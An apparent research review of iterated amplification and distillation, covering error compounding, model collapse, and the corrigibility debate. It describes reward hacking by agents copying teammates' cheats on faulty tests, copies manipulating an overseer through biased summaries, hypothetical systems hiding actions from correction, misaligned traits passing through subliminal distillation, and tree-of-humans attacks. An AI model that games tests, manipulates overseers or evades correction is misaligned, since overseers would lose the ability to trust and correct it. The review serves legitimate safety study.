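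Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) found almost the reverse in *IdeaTaste*. They gave six models the research literature up to 2025 and compared more than 90,000 proposals with what researchers published in 2026. The models matched people in broad direction but fell far behind in concrete approaches. The two results may conflict less than they seem to, because *IdeaTaste* tests prediction as much as quality. It rewards proposals that resemble what people went on to do, so a better approach that nobody tried would count as a failure.

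The evidence from late 2026 fits Ord's suggestion better than *AI 2027*'s assumption, though the boundary is in a different place. Models do very well wherever work produces a score they can learn from, and this now includes designing experiments, which many people would have called a matter of taste. They do much worse at deciding which problems are worth working on. Skill at checkable tasks has spread to some related work, but it hasn't yet produced a judge that could replace a proof checker.

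Developers could try to train such a judge on results instead of opinions, by carrying out many proposals and recording which ones proved fruitful. This would give the judge a real standard to learn from, but each example would take weeks or months of research, compared with about ten minutes of a researcher's time in *TASTE*.

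## How errors and shrinking gains can stop the loop

Even with a good judge, the loop has to work many times in a row. The model can keep improving, plateau or get worse.

The model keeps improving while amplification adds more than distillation loses, and it plateaus when the two are equal, as Ord thinks happened to AlphaGo Zero. A plateau does no damage, because each new model is about as good as the one before. The model gets worse when a round passes on something harmful, such as a mistake that later rounds build on, a habit of gaming the reward (for example, by always answering 1), or a narrower range of answers.

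A decline can look like progress for a while, because a model's average score can rise even as the number of problems it can solve in many attempts falls. The next round depends on solutions the model finds only rarely.

### How small errors add up

Suppose the amplified system needs 64 steps to reach a result, each step is 99% reliable, and one wrong step ruins everything. The result is right about 53% of the time:

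```
0.99^64 ≈ 0.53
```

Now suppose three copies work on each step independently, and the system continues with the answer that at least two of them give. A step then fails only if two or more copies fail, and the result is right about 98% of the time:

```
0.99³ + 3 · 0.99² · 0.01 ≈ 0.9997
0.9997^64 ≈ 0.98
```

The system has to vote at every step to get this benefit. If three copies each worked through all 64 steps and voted only at the end, at least two would be right just 54% of the time.

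Errors matter even more in the loop because each model's mistakes end up in the next model's training data. The table follows a model whose amplified answers are each right only if ten answers from its copies are all right. It assumes that mistakes are independent and that distillation copies the amplified system's error rate exactly.

| Chance that an answer is wrong | At the start | After 1 round | After 2 rounds | After 3 rounds |
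|---|---|---|---|---|
| No voting | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| Three copies vote on each of the ten answers | 0.1% | 0.003% | almost 0 | almost 0 |
| The same voting, worse starting model | 5% | 7% | 13% | 39% |

The second and third rows use the same procedure but have opposite outcomes. Voting turns a small error rate ε into about 3ε², and relying on ten answers multiplies that by ten, to about 30ε². The error rate therefore shrinks only if it starts below a threshold of a little over 3%. Real distillation would add new mistakes in every round, so the rate wouldn't fall to zero, but voting could keep it low if those mistakes were rare enough.

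### Reliability amplification

*Reliability amplification* is Christiano's term for combining several copies that usually work into a group that works more often. It is meant to run alongside ordinary amplification, which makes the system more capable but less reliable. In *universality and security amplification*, Christiano imagines that each copy of himself has a one-in-a-million chance per day of wanting to destroy the world, and hopes that a group could reduce this to one in a billion. The same arithmetic applies to ordinary mistakes.

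A simple majority vote works when there is one right answer, but three copies asked to plan a company's budget may propose three different good plans, none of which gets a majority. In Christiano's scheme, the copies therefore discuss their proposals first, and then each approves as many as it likes. For a long task, they also need to agree on the reasons behind the plan, so that the others can carry on if one copy fails later. This discussion takes time that the copies could have spent on the problem, so making them more reliable reduces their ability somewhat. Christiano thought it plausible, but not certain, that the two kinds of amplification together would still produce a net improvement.

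Voting fails when copies share a mistake. Suppose the model gets each of 63 of the 64 steps right 99% of the time, but gets the remaining step right only 10% of the time. Without voting, the result is right about 5% of the time. Voting at every step lowers that to less than 3%, because a majority gets the remaining step right only 2.8% of the time. Adding more copies of the same model doesn't solve the problem of inputs that make nearly every copy fail, which Christiano treated separately and called security amplification.

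### A million steps without a mistake

In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) tested voting at every step on the Towers of Hanoi. The puzzle is to move a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing any disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. Their system, MAKER, called GPT-4.1-mini separately for each vote on each move and completed the puzzle without an error.

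MAKER keeps asking until one answer is *k* votes ahead of every other. If each vote is right with probability *p* and there is only one competing wrong answer, the chance of choosing correctly is:

```
P(step right) = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p) / p)^k)
```

If each vote has a 99% chance of being correct, requiring a lead of three votes gives about a 34% chance of getting through all the steps, and requiring a lead of four gives about 99%. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so very long tasks need few extra votes. GPT-4.1-mini usually made about one error per thousand answers, and a lead of three was enough.

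MAKER also discards answers that are longer than 750 tokens or badly formatted, because those answers are more likely to come from faulty reasoning. Discarding them barely changed the average error rate, but it removed many cases in which the first two votes on a step were both wrong.

One move, number 10,241, still needed 18 votes. The model received each peg as a list of disks with the top disk last, but in some answers it mistook the first disk for the top one. Those answers made the same illegal move, putting disk 13 onto disk 14 when disk 2 was actually on top. They wrote down the resulting stack in two different ways, so MAKER counted their votes separately, which may have helped the right answer win. If the misreading had been slightly more common, it could have ruined a million-step run.

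The steps were so simple that a few lines of code could do them. Each prompt contained the puzzle's current state, the previous move and a complete strategy: if the previous move didn't involve the smallest disk, move that disk one peg clockwise, and otherwise make the only legal move that doesn't involve it. Meyerson and colleagues say they tested whether models can carry out a plan, not whether they can devise one. In a smaller experiment, they let the model choose how to split up multiplications and used voting on the splits as well. It got every product of two five-digit numbers right and about 95% of those with six digits.

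MAKER is good evidence that random errors need not stop an amplified system, no matter how long the task is, but it is weak evidence that the same holds for research or policy, where nobody can supply the strategy in advance and many mistakes come from misunderstandings that copies of the model share.

### Five generations of planners

Tests of the whole loop over several rounds are still rare. In *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs*, Corrêa, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) imitated what happens when people post a model's best answers online and a company trains the next model on them. They gave Qwen3 4B, a small model, three kinds of planning task, with 1,000 tasks of each kind. A program checked the plans, and the researchers trained the next generation on the valid ones from the current and earlier generations. If several plans solved the same task, they kept the shortest.

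| Tasks solved out of 1,000 | Original model | Gen. 1 | Gen. 2 | Gen. 3 | Gen. 4 | Gen. 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rearranging stacks of blocks | 52 | 110 | 132 | 149 | 142 | 154 |
| Directing Mars rovers | 41 | 131 | 201 | 207 | 192 | 206 |
| Sokoban (pushing boxes through a maze) | 33 | 58 | 73 | 80 | 94 | 97 |

The gains were large at first but slowed sharply after the third generation, or after the fourth in Sokoban. By then the model still failed at least about four-fifths of the tasks, so it hadn't run out of problems to learn from. In runs of up to ten generations, the model improved less after the fifth, and Corrêa and colleagues saw no sign of collapse.

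Some of the late progress doesn't show in the averages. Between the third and fifth generations, the average for the rover tasks didn't rise, but the number of tasks the model solved in all three runs went from 87 to 105. The model was becoming more consistent on tasks it could already sometimes solve.

The researchers tested each generation on the same tasks that had supplied its training data, so it could have memorised some solutions. But memorisation can't explain much of the result in the blocks tasks, because the fifth generation trained on valid plans for 356 tasks and solved only 154 on average. Later generations also found longer plans, many of them up to 35 steps, while the original model's plans mostly had 20 steps or fewer.

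### Hundreds of small rounds

Li, Yavuz and Joty (2026), in *RISE*, used much smaller rounds, most of them with just 64 problems. They don't give a total number of rounds, but their charts run to about 250. Each round starts with reinforcement learning on problems with known answers. The researchers then build a teacher by continuing in the direction in which the model has recently changed:

```
teacher = earlier model + β · (current model − earlier model),   with β > 1
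```

The subtraction applies to the models' parameters or, in another version, to their token probabilities. With β = 1.2, the teacher lies 20% further along than the current model. The current model learns from this teacher by on-policy distillation, and then the next round starts. Like an amplified system, the teacher is made from the student and changes as the student does, but it has no extra time or helpers, so this isn't amplification in the usual sense.

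The method worked better than reinforcement learning alone. Qwen3-8B's average on six mathematics tests rose from 43.2% to 62.7%, compared with 60.0% for reinforcement learning alone. The average for a model from the OLMo family rose from 27.7% to 56.4%, compared with 47.6% for reinforcement learning alone.

The room for such steps shrank as training went on. In a separate test, Li and colleagues took a smaller model during ordinary reinforcement learning and exaggerated the change that training had made so far. After 50 steps, doubling the change added 7.3 points to the model's score on a mathematics competition. After 100 steps, doubling it lowered the score by about 15 points, and after 200, increasing it by half lowered the score by 7.7.

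A simplified picture explains why. Suppose training moves the model in a straight line towards the best version it can reach, and the model has covered a fraction *f* of the way. The exaggerated version is closer to the goal than the current model only if:

```
β < 2/f − 1
```

β can be as high as 3 halfway there, but it has to stay below about 1.2 at 90% of the way. Real training doesn't follow a straight line, but this picture matches the pattern in the test and is why the researchers gradually reduced β to 1. On programming tests, their method improved faster than reinforcement learning alone but plateaued at about the same level.

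They also caused a rapid decline by leaving out the reinforcement learning. Each round then exaggerated whatever the previous round had changed, whether or not those changes led to right answers. Within 60 steps, accuracy on a standard mathematics test fell to 2.4%, and the model's answers grew from about 2,000 tokens to the 8,000-token limit.

### Does reinforcement learning add ability?

Corrêa and colleagues prove that training a model on its own correct answers changes it in the same direction as a simple form of reinforcement learning in which a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0. The two match because answers that score 0 drop out of the calculation. So if reinforcement learning can't add new abilities, a loop that filters and copies a model's own answers may not be able to either.

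Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, argued that current reinforcement learning methods mostly make models more likely to give answers they could already produce. They compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the original models caught up and then solved more problems when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On one set of mathematics problems, a 32-billion-parameter model with 128 attempts per problem solved about 9 percentage points more before training than after.

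An invented example with two problems shows how both results can be true:

| | Problem A | Problem B | Average with 1 attempt | Average with 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of success before training | 30% | 1% | 15.5% | 96% |
| Chance of success after training | 90% | 0.01% | 45% | 51% |

The trained model looks almost three times as good in ordinary use, but it has practically lost the ability to solve problem B.

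Guessing the right numbers doesn't seem to explain the original models' successes. Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind the rarest successes on a school mathematics test and found that, for 24 of 25 problems, at least one of the original model's attempts was sound. Guessing also can't explain the programming results, because an answer has to pass a whole set of tests. In one training run, success on the first attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while coverage at 256 attempts steadily fell.

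According to *BroRL* (2025), the ProRL project found that prolonged reinforcement learning can extend what a model is able to solve. If so, the earlier experiments may have stopped too soon. But Yue and colleagues saw coverage fall during training, which suggests that more steps of the same kind aren't enough and that the details of the training matter.

Newer results support both sides. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school mathematics problems that a small model got right only after training. The original model solved all 29 within 64 attempts. Short training mostly taught the model to format its answers properly, though longer training also modestly improved its reasoning. *What Broke & Why* (November 2026) reported that reinforcement learning raised Qwen3-14B's success on the first attempt by 2.1 points but lowered the share of problems it solved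 within 64 attempts from 66.7% to 63.3%.

Models that use tools have shown the opposite pattern. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026), the trained model's lead over the original grew with more attempts, mainly because the trained model made better use of the information it had looked up. *KARL* (2026) describes a search agent that, after three iterations of training, scored higher with two attempts than the original model did with sixteen. Sixteen attempts are too few to show whether the original model would catch up, since Yue and colleagues often saw this happen only after many more. The widening lead in the first study is therefore better evidence.

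The way errors compound over many steps may explain part of the difference. Suppose a task takes 20 steps and the original model gets each one right half the time. It completes the whole task about once in a million attempts, so 256 attempts would almost certainly all fail. If training raises the chance of getting each step right from 50% to 90%, the model completes the task 12% of the time without having learned any new steps. If this is right, making existing answers more likely helps little on short problems and a lot on long ones, so the strongest version of the sceptical argument is hard to defend for long tasks.

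### When every attempt fails

The loss of rare answers matters most to the next round. In the invented example, an amplified system with 256 attempts and a reliable checker would solve problem B 92% of the time before training and 2.5% afterwards. Amplification can select only from what the model produces, so it would rarely have a solution to problem B to pass on.

Reinforcement learning suffers from the same shortage. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, explain this with the formula that GRPO uses to decide how strongly to encourage each attempt:

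```
advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / (spread of the group's rewards + a tiny constant)
```

The group consists of several attempts at one problem. If they all fail, every reward equals the average of 0, so every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from the problem. The same happens if they all succeed. With eight attempts, a problem that the model solves 1% of the time produces at least one success in about 8% of groups. A problem it solves 0.01% of the time does so in fewer than one group in a thousand. The model therefore tends to learn little from the hardest problems, and more problems become this hard for it as its attempts become less varied.

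Cai and colleagues tried to restart learning on such problems. In each of three rounds, they gave the model 256 attempts at every problem to find the limit of its ability. They trained it on a teacher's worked solutions to just 20 problems near or beyond that limit, then used reinforcement learning. Across five models, the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts rose by an average of 9.8 percentage points over the original models. Reinforcement learning without the worked solutions lowered it by 0.5 points.

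This is encouraging because very little new material moved the limit, but that material came from outside the model. Yue and colleagues likewise found that a model solved more problems, at every number of attempts they tried, after learning from DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model. In the loop, the amplified system has to take the place of that stronger teacher. Distillation can widen the model's range if the amplified system reaches new solutions by splitting problems or using tools, but it is more likely to narrow the range if the system only picks the best of the model's usual answers.

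### Model collapse

Variety can shrink even when no outputs are rewarded. Suppose 1% of the texts in a collection contain a certain rare idea, and a model learns to write it equally often. If a second model trains on 100 texts from the first, there is a 37% chance that none of them contains the idea. In that case the second model never learns it, and neither does any model trained only on the second model's output. Common ideas are far less likely to be missed, so each generation tends to write more ordinary text than the last.

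Researchers call this *model collapse*, which Ilia Shumailov and others described in *Nature* in 2024. According to Corrêa and colleagues' summary of that work, repeatedly training a model on its own output makes its rarer outputs disappear, and its performance can deteriorate until it collapses. Those experiments kept all the generated data without checking it, whereas the loop is designed to check data before keeping it.

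Keeping the original data prevents much of the damage. If half of every generation's training texts come from the original collection, about 0.5% of all the texts will contain the rare idea however badly the generated half has narrowed, so one unlucky sample can't eliminate it for good. This protects ideas already in the original collection, but a new solution that the model has found only once can still disappear unless developers save it too. The planning study saved such solutions by carrying forward valid plans from every earlier generation.

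Filtering also helps by keeping mistakes out of the training data. Corrêa and colleagues repeated the blocks experiment without checking the plans, so each generation also trained on failed attempts. The number of solved tasks rose from 52 to 84 by the third generation, probably because the model got better at the format, then fell to 79 by the fifth. With the filter, the number reached 154, with 356 training examples instead of 4,017. The gap between the two versions is far too large to be chance, though the small drop without the filter could be.

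Filtering for correctness doesn't by itself preserve variety, and a filter that always keeps the shortest plan may reduce it. Corrêa and colleagues saw no collapse over ten generations, but they trained each generation afresh from the original Qwen3 model on the saved plans, so each one started with the original model's full range of answers. A loop that always trains its latest model further would not have that protection.

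## Whether good behaviour survives repeated copying and combination

Rare solutions can disappear over many rounds of copying, and good behaviour might disappear in the same way. Developers can tell from a falling test score that something is wrong, but a model that has picked up a harmful aim may keep scoring higher in every round.

### The safety case as an induction

Christiano's argument for safety has the form of a mathematical induction, which proves something for the first case and then shows that each case passes it on to the next. In Cotra's notation, it has three parts:

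```
Start:          A[0] behaves as H would want.
Amplification:  if A[n] does, then Amplify(H, A[n]) does too.
Distillation:   if Amplify(H, A[n]) does, then A[n+1] does too.
```

If all three are true, every later model behaves as H would want, however capable it becomes. H never has to judge a superhuman model unaided, because H always has help from copies nearly as capable as that model.

The process relies at the start on H having good intentions and on the first model having learned them, rather than something that only resembled them in training. Amplification relies on good answers to the parts producing a good answer to the whole. Distillation relies on the student also behaving well in situations the training examples didn't cover.

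An induction normally needs each step to work perfectly, and real training never does. Let e(n) be how far the model's behaviour has drifted from what H wants after *n* rounds. Suppose each round adds one unit of new error and multiplies the old error by *c*:

```
e(n+1) = c · e(n) + 1
```

Suppose drift starts at zero, and each round multiplies the existing drift by *c* and adds 1 unit. After 50 rounds, the drift is 50 units if *c* is 1 and about 1,164 if *c* is 1.1. If *c* is one half, the drift never reaches 2, however many rounds follow. So the safety case can hold despite imperfect steps if something keeps shrinking the old errors.

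Christiano hoped that *corrigibility* would preserve good behaviour through repeated copying and combination. Roughly, a corrigible system tries to help its user and keeps the user in control. Wei Dai explained the idea in a comment on Stuart Armstrong's *Problems with Amplification/Distillation* (2018). A model with slightly wrong values has a reason to stop people from correcting them, whereas a model that is slightly less corrigible than intended should still let people fix it. Dai warned that this advantage might be illusory, and that it depends on H, the human being amplified, also being corrigible, so the scheme fails from the start if H is, for example, a religious fanatic.

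### Yudkowsky's objections and Christiano's replies

In March 2018 Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote down why he thought the scheme wouldn't work, and Christiano added replies between the paragraphs.

Yudkowsky's objection to amplification extends the point that people could carry out a program that none of them understands. He argued that, in the same way, a group could lack a virtue that all its members have. He pictured a bureaucracy of people who each work for one day and never see the overall plan. If together they design an AI using advanced calculus that none of them understands, they can't tell whether the design will do good or harm, so their good intentions can't influence it.

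Christiano agreed that well-meaning parts don't guarantee a well-meaning whole, but argued more narrowly that harmful aims come from optimisation, a search for whatever scores best on some measure. If the copies don't search for harmful things, and H combines them without starting such a search, Christiano saw nothing that would push the system towards a harmful aim. Christiano conceded that well-meaning copies could still carry out a harmful search together, and thought that whether they can avoid it depends on whether hard thinking splits into steps that people understand, which experiments could test.

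This reply holds for only some kinds of amplification. Running a model 50 times and keeping the answer H likes best is already a small search for answers that H approves of. This is another reason Christiano's argument doesn't cover the versions of the loop in Ord's essay and *AI 2027*.

Yudkowsky next argued that it is easy to check that a program solves a Rubik's Cube, but much harder to check that it does nothing else, such as using the computer's memory to send out phone signals. An exact copy of a trustworthy person would avoid this problem because it would have only that person's properties. Yudkowsky considered this the most interesting idea in the scheme, but he thought exact imitation was harder to achieve than superhuman ability. For example, it is easier to build a Go program that beats the nineteenth-century master Shusaku than one whose games a scholar can't tell from his. A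 model that could imitate people exactly would therefore probably be more capable than they are, and developers would have to make it safe before the loop could start.

Christiano agreed that perfect imitation was implausible and planned to rely on two other safeguards. The first is an overseer who can spot harmful side effects because they are more capable than the model and can inspect its workings. The second is a set of techniques for finding the situations in which a model would behave worst. Christiano said both safeguards would be hard to achieve, and that proof that either was impossible would largely rule out the approach.

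Yudkowsky argued that the effect of imperfect imitation depends on the kind of flaw. A slightly less intelligent copy of Christiano probably won't hide a transmitter in a program. But a copy that merely passes for human in conversation could have any flaw that people can't detect, and the next model would learn from a whole system of such copies. Yudkowsky also expected a system much cleverer than its judges to manipulate them if training rewarded it for their approval. Christiano wanted to design the process so that flaws would make the models less competent without giving them bad aims. Such models would make many mistakes, but the mistakes wouldn't be part of a plan.

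Christiano and Yudkowsky agreed that most of the difficulties were legitimate, but Christiano argued that other approaches to AI safety face many of the same ones. Yudkowsky concluded that the scheme would work only for someone who already had a safe superintelligence, but still recommended giving Christiano as much money as he could use.

Language models have since shown that AI can loosely imitate people well before it reaches superhuman ability, so the loop can at least start with a less dangerous system than Yudkowsky feared. But by Yudkowsky's argument, loose imitation offers no protection against hidden flaws.

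### Well-behaved at which tasks?

Armstrong's post raised a problem with the word "preserve": good behaviour is relative to a set of tasks and available actions. A spam filter that can only sort messages is harmless, but the same program might not be if it could also send them. It may be possible to check that A[n+1] is as safe as A[n] on the old tasks with the old options. But the loop exists to produce models that do new things and have more options, and the check doesn't cover those.

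Splitting up the work makes good behaviour harder to preserve, because a copy with a small task may lack the context to recognise harm. For example, a copy driving someone to an important meeting has to decide whether it may run over a pigeon. In most cities the answer hardly matters, but it matters a great deal if the bird is the last male of its species. Giving every copy the full context would defeat the purpose of splitting the work, and nobody can write a specification that covers every such case.

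Armstrong also worried that in later rounds H can't understand the problem without summaries and predictions from the copies. The copies can then lead H to almost any decision by choosing what to emphasise. They can do this without lying or conspiring, because if they all share a bias, their summaries will lean the same way even if every statement in them is true.

H could make this worse through a habit that looks harmless, such as asking several copies for a plan and stopping as soon as one produces a plan H likes. Distillation then favours whatever gets H's approval fastest. Armstrong argued that after a few rounds the models could be extremely good at manipulating H. If H rejects models that show signs of manipulation, training favours models that don't show them, which include both honest models and skilled manipulators. An H who distrusts the people overseeing later rounds might also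 deliberately use the copies to steer those people, with good intentions, and the next model would learn to do the same.

The point about H's approval is the most worrying of these because things can go wrong without anyone wanting anything bad. It also resembles the collapse that Shafayat and colleagues saw when they rewarded a model for agreeing with itself. Armstrong thought that each loophole could be patched, but that patching until nobody can find another is a terrible way to make something safe. He was more positive about running a shorter loop, perhaps ten rounds, and using the resulting model to help work out what humans value, instead of trusting a hundredth model to have preserved those values.

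Armstrong left corrigibility out of this first critique and wrote a second after Dai pointed out the omission. *The limits of corrigibility* argues that, outside a few simple cases, keeping people in control requires working out what they value. For example, an AI that must not manipulate its user needs some account of which ways of changing a person's mind are acceptable. Christiano conceded in reply that nobody had defined corrigibility precisely and that no known training method would ensure it.

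### The prize for finding a fatal flaw

In *Prize for probable problems* (2018), Christiano offered $10,000 for the best evidence that the approach was doomed. Half the prize went to Wei Dai for *Can corrigibility be learned safely?*, which criticizes the approach's use of people to do small pieces of work.

A long message could mislead or manipulate the person reading it, and nobody can test all possible long messages in advance. Christiano therefore proposed showing each person so little at a time that they would only ever face about a billion common queries. But this prevents people from using everything they know. A bilingual person translates a sentence using a feel for both languages that they can't put into words. If each helper gets only a fragment of the sentence, nobody can use that feel for the whole.

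Dai argued that corrigibility depends on the same kind of knowledge. To help someone without taking control away from them, you have to work out what they want, notice when a request is ambiguous and weigh the request against their other values. People can't explain how they do this, so the skill would be lost when the work is cut into pieces. A system built from the pieces would be too literal. Asked to make some money, it might secretly break into a bank because no part of it knew that the user would object. It could try to learn these skills from people outside the system, but it would again face the original choice between large pieces of their work, which could corrupt it, and small pieces, which leave out what it needs to learn.

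Christiano replied that the bank robbery would be incompetent but not necessarily incorrigible. It would be incorrigible if the system hid the theft *because* it knew that the user would otherwise correct it. Christiano thought that avoiding such deliberate evasion was a much more modest goal than understanding people well, and that a system that achieved it could learn the rest gradually as people corrected it.

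Even the modest goal is hard, because small differences in how a question is worded can change how a copy behaves. If H asks a copy which action is best according to a list of the user's values, the copy will optimise for the list, mistakes included, and an action that stops the user from correcting the list may score well. Christiano suggested asking what to do *given that* the list is H's best guess at the user's values. The copy then has a reason to check with the user. In a large tree, people or copies would have to get the wording right in every question they ask.

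Dai had understood corrigibility to include being good at modelling the user, and later added a note that Christiano used the word differently. Christiano called the criticism reasonable but not decisive. He also acknowledged that a giant organisation of aligned agents can be unaligned, and that the inductive argument "isn't trivial". One participant noted that people who see a lot at once may be competent but unsafe, while people who see very little may be safe but incompetent, and that nobody knows whether an amount in between would work.

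Eric Langlois won $3,000 for arguing that small pieces may not even provide the security they are meant to. Systems with simple parts can very often run any program. In one well-known type of attack, an intruder who can't add code to a computer strings together fragments of its existing code to make it do something new. Similarly, a carefully chosen question might make a tree of people carry out an attacker's program, though each person sees only a harmless step. Another participant added that people who see so little are less likely to notice the attack. The remaining $2,000 went to a post that clearly explained one of the scheme's design constraints.

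### When one agent's cheating spreads to others

Researchers can now test part of the amplification step, because many models already work in groups. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents, which are models that use tools to carry out a task. Each agent got a programming problem with a faulty test that no correct program could pass. The instructions were to report any problem it couldn't solve as specified, and not to write code just to pass the tests. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass anyway.

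The results below come from several experiments, all with GPT-5.6 Luna. Some agents worked alone, while others could open a file of code that their teammates had submitted, usually marked as accepted or rejected.

| Situation | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Working alone | 7% |
| Only honest work in the file | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, marked as accepted | 94% |
| The same, with a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |
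| A teammate's cheat, almost always rejected by an AI reviewer | 34% |
| An accepted cheat and a warning from an honest agent | 82% |
| An unmarked cheat and the same warning | 20% |

Vaid offers two explanations, and both are probably partly true. The first is that agents treat the mark of acceptance as permission to cheat. Even among agents working alone, 30 of 68 cheated after reading that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. The second is that the file shows agents how to cheat, which helps explain why many copied code that the reviewer had rejected.

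The study is strong evidence against the simplest form of the amplification step. A model that usually behaves well alone can behave badly in a group of its own copies, even with no change to its training. Testing one copy therefore isn't enough to show that the amplified system is safe.

Vaid's study is weaker evidence about copies working for a careful overseer. In most of the experiments, an automatic test with a known fault decided what to accept, and Vaid planted the first cheat. A careful H would accept fewer cheats, although a loop that trains on checkable tasks also relies on automatic tests. All the tasks were programming problems of one type. The models also didn't fully meet the induction's starting condition, since 7% of the agents cheated with nobody to copy. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated after seeing an accepted cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. A better-behaved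 starting model might therefore be enough, but Vaid mentions another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than one of OpenAI's models.

H can also stop the copies from seeing each other's work. After seeing an accepted cheat, agents cheated on a new problem in the same conversation 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents that had seen an empty file. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%, so separation removed most of the effect. This supports the small, isolated tasks that Dai criticised, though the design that best prevents bad habits from spreading may also leave out the most context.

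Rejecting a cheat isn't enough to stop it spreading if the other copies can still read it. H could delete rejected work from the file, but Vaid didn't test whether that would help. Any cheat H accepts by mistake also goes into the next model's training data, and Vaid leaves open whether it has a lasting effect there.

### A teacher's traits in harmless-looking data

Filtering out bad examples before distillation can fail to stop a student model from picking up its teacher's traits. Alex Cloud and colleagues found such a case in 2025 and called it *subliminal learning*. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. The researchers tell a teacher model that it loves cats and have it continue lists of three-digit numbers. They throw out anything that isn't a number and train a student on the rest. When they ask the student for its favourite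 animal, it often chooses cats. Students have picked up harmful behaviour in the same way from a misaligned teacher's numbers, code and reasoning.

The effect occurs mainly when the teacher and student start from the same model. According to Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, Cloud and colleagues proved that one small enough training step on *any* of such a teacher's output moves the student's parameters towards the teacher's. A simplified calculation shows why. Let Δ be the small difference between the teacher's parameters and the student's, and let *J* be the matrix that converts a small change in parameters into the resulting change in output on the training texts. The teacher's output then differs from the student's by about *J*Δ. A training step that reduces the squared difference changes the student's parameters by *s*:

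```
s = η · Jᵀ J Δ
s · Δ = η · ‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0
```

Here η is the step size. The second line measures how far the step goes in the teacher's direction, which can't be negative, whatever the texts are about. The result covers only a single small step and doesn't predict which traits will transfer. But the loop often meets the result's main condition, because each new model usually starts as a copy of the one that helped teach it.

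In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) tested more serious traits and more of the methods a loop might use. They trained teachers to give harmful answers to one kind of request, such as requests for medical advice. Students then learned from these teachers on harmless material. When this material was the teacher's answers to ordinary requests, another model first removed any harmful ones. The table shows how often the student, Llama-3.1-8B, later gave harmful but coherent answers. Its rate before training was 6.7%, and the teachers' average was 83.3%.

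| How the student learned | From ordinary requests | From mathematics problems |
|---|---|---|
| Copying the teacher's answers | 57.6% | 25.6% |
| Matching the teacher's probabilities on those answers | 71.5% | 31.8% |
| On-policy distillation | 67.2% | 24.5% |

On-policy distillation on ordinary requests made the student about ten times as likely to give harmful answers, even though it never trained on text the teacher wrote. When the researchers removed the student's own harmful answers before every update, the final rate was about the same. A careful H who read all the training data would therefore have found nothing wrong with it, and would have had to examine the teacher to catch the problem.

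The student also stayed below its teacher in every case. With on-policy distillation on ordinary requests, it picked up about 79% of the teacher's excess over the starting rate. If each later student did the same and nothing renewed the trait, about 9% of the original excess would remain after ten rounds. When Askin and colleagues ran the experiment in reverse, well-behaved teachers brought misaligned students almost back to normal. That is mildly encouraging for Christiano's hope that errors shrink, though the researchers suggest the students may have recovered so easily because they had extensive safety training before the experiment.

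It is unclear how far these results apply to large training runs. In Nief and colleagues' experiments with open models, the effect appeared with LoRA, which trains a small add-on and leaves the model's original parameters unchanged, but disappeared when they trained all the parameters. It also depended on the instructions at the start of the conversation. In one test, a student trained on numbers from a wolf-loving teacher mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers with the instructions used in training and 13% without them. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) also reports subliminal learning only with this limited kind of training. But Cloud and colleagues got their strongest results through OpenAI's training service, whose method is not public. Askin and colleagues also used LoRA, so their figures don't settle the question.

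Egan and colleagues propose a way to identify an unknown trait that a model inherits from its teacher. The teacher writes training data for several unrelated tasks, and the researchers train a separate copy of the starting model on each set. The copies learn different skills, but the teacher's trait changes all of them in much the same way. The researchers calculate which change is most consistent across the copies, then exaggerate it until the model starts bringing up the trait in unrelated conversations. Once they know what the trait is, they can subtract the change. The method worked for animal preferences, with almost no loss of skill.

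The method assumes that the trait doesn't help with the tasks, which is true of a fondness for owls but less likely to be true of the trait Armstrong feared. If H's approval decides which answers go into the training data, a habit of telling H what H wants to hear helps with every task, and the calculation may be unable to separate it from real skill.

### Do traits grow over many rounds?

In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) followed traits through repeated rounds of training. An operation is idempotent if repeating it changes nothing. The researchers gave models one of seven traits, including flattery, contempt for humanity, superstitious optimism and general misalignment. They trained each new model on the previous model's output, and another model rated how strongly the trait showed, from 1 to 100. They counted a trait as amplified if it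 rose at least 15 points above its starting level in the fourth round or later.

When each round was plain imitation, the traits mostly persisted or faded. In one set of 270 trials, where models wrote free-form documents for their successors to learn from, traits grew in only 12. Where models imitated each other's chat replies, some traits lasted for 20 rounds without growing. When traits did grow, the result was sensitive to small changes. Superstitious optimism grew when the first model learned it from 24 examples but faded when there were 26. It never grew again in ten repeats of that experiment with different random choices, although flattery grew again in five of ten. Growth also tended to ruin the model, and the superstitious one ended up answering almost entirely in lucky emojis.

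Preference training gave a very different result. The researchers repeatedly trained a model to prefer its own latest answers to the original model's, with each round continuing from the last. Traits grew reliably, in some runs to an extreme, and the answers often stayed fairly coherent, though the sentences got shorter. The growth mostly disappeared when every round restarted from the original model. In the drift formula, imitation from a fresh start usually kept *c* at or below 1, while continual preference training pushed it above 1.

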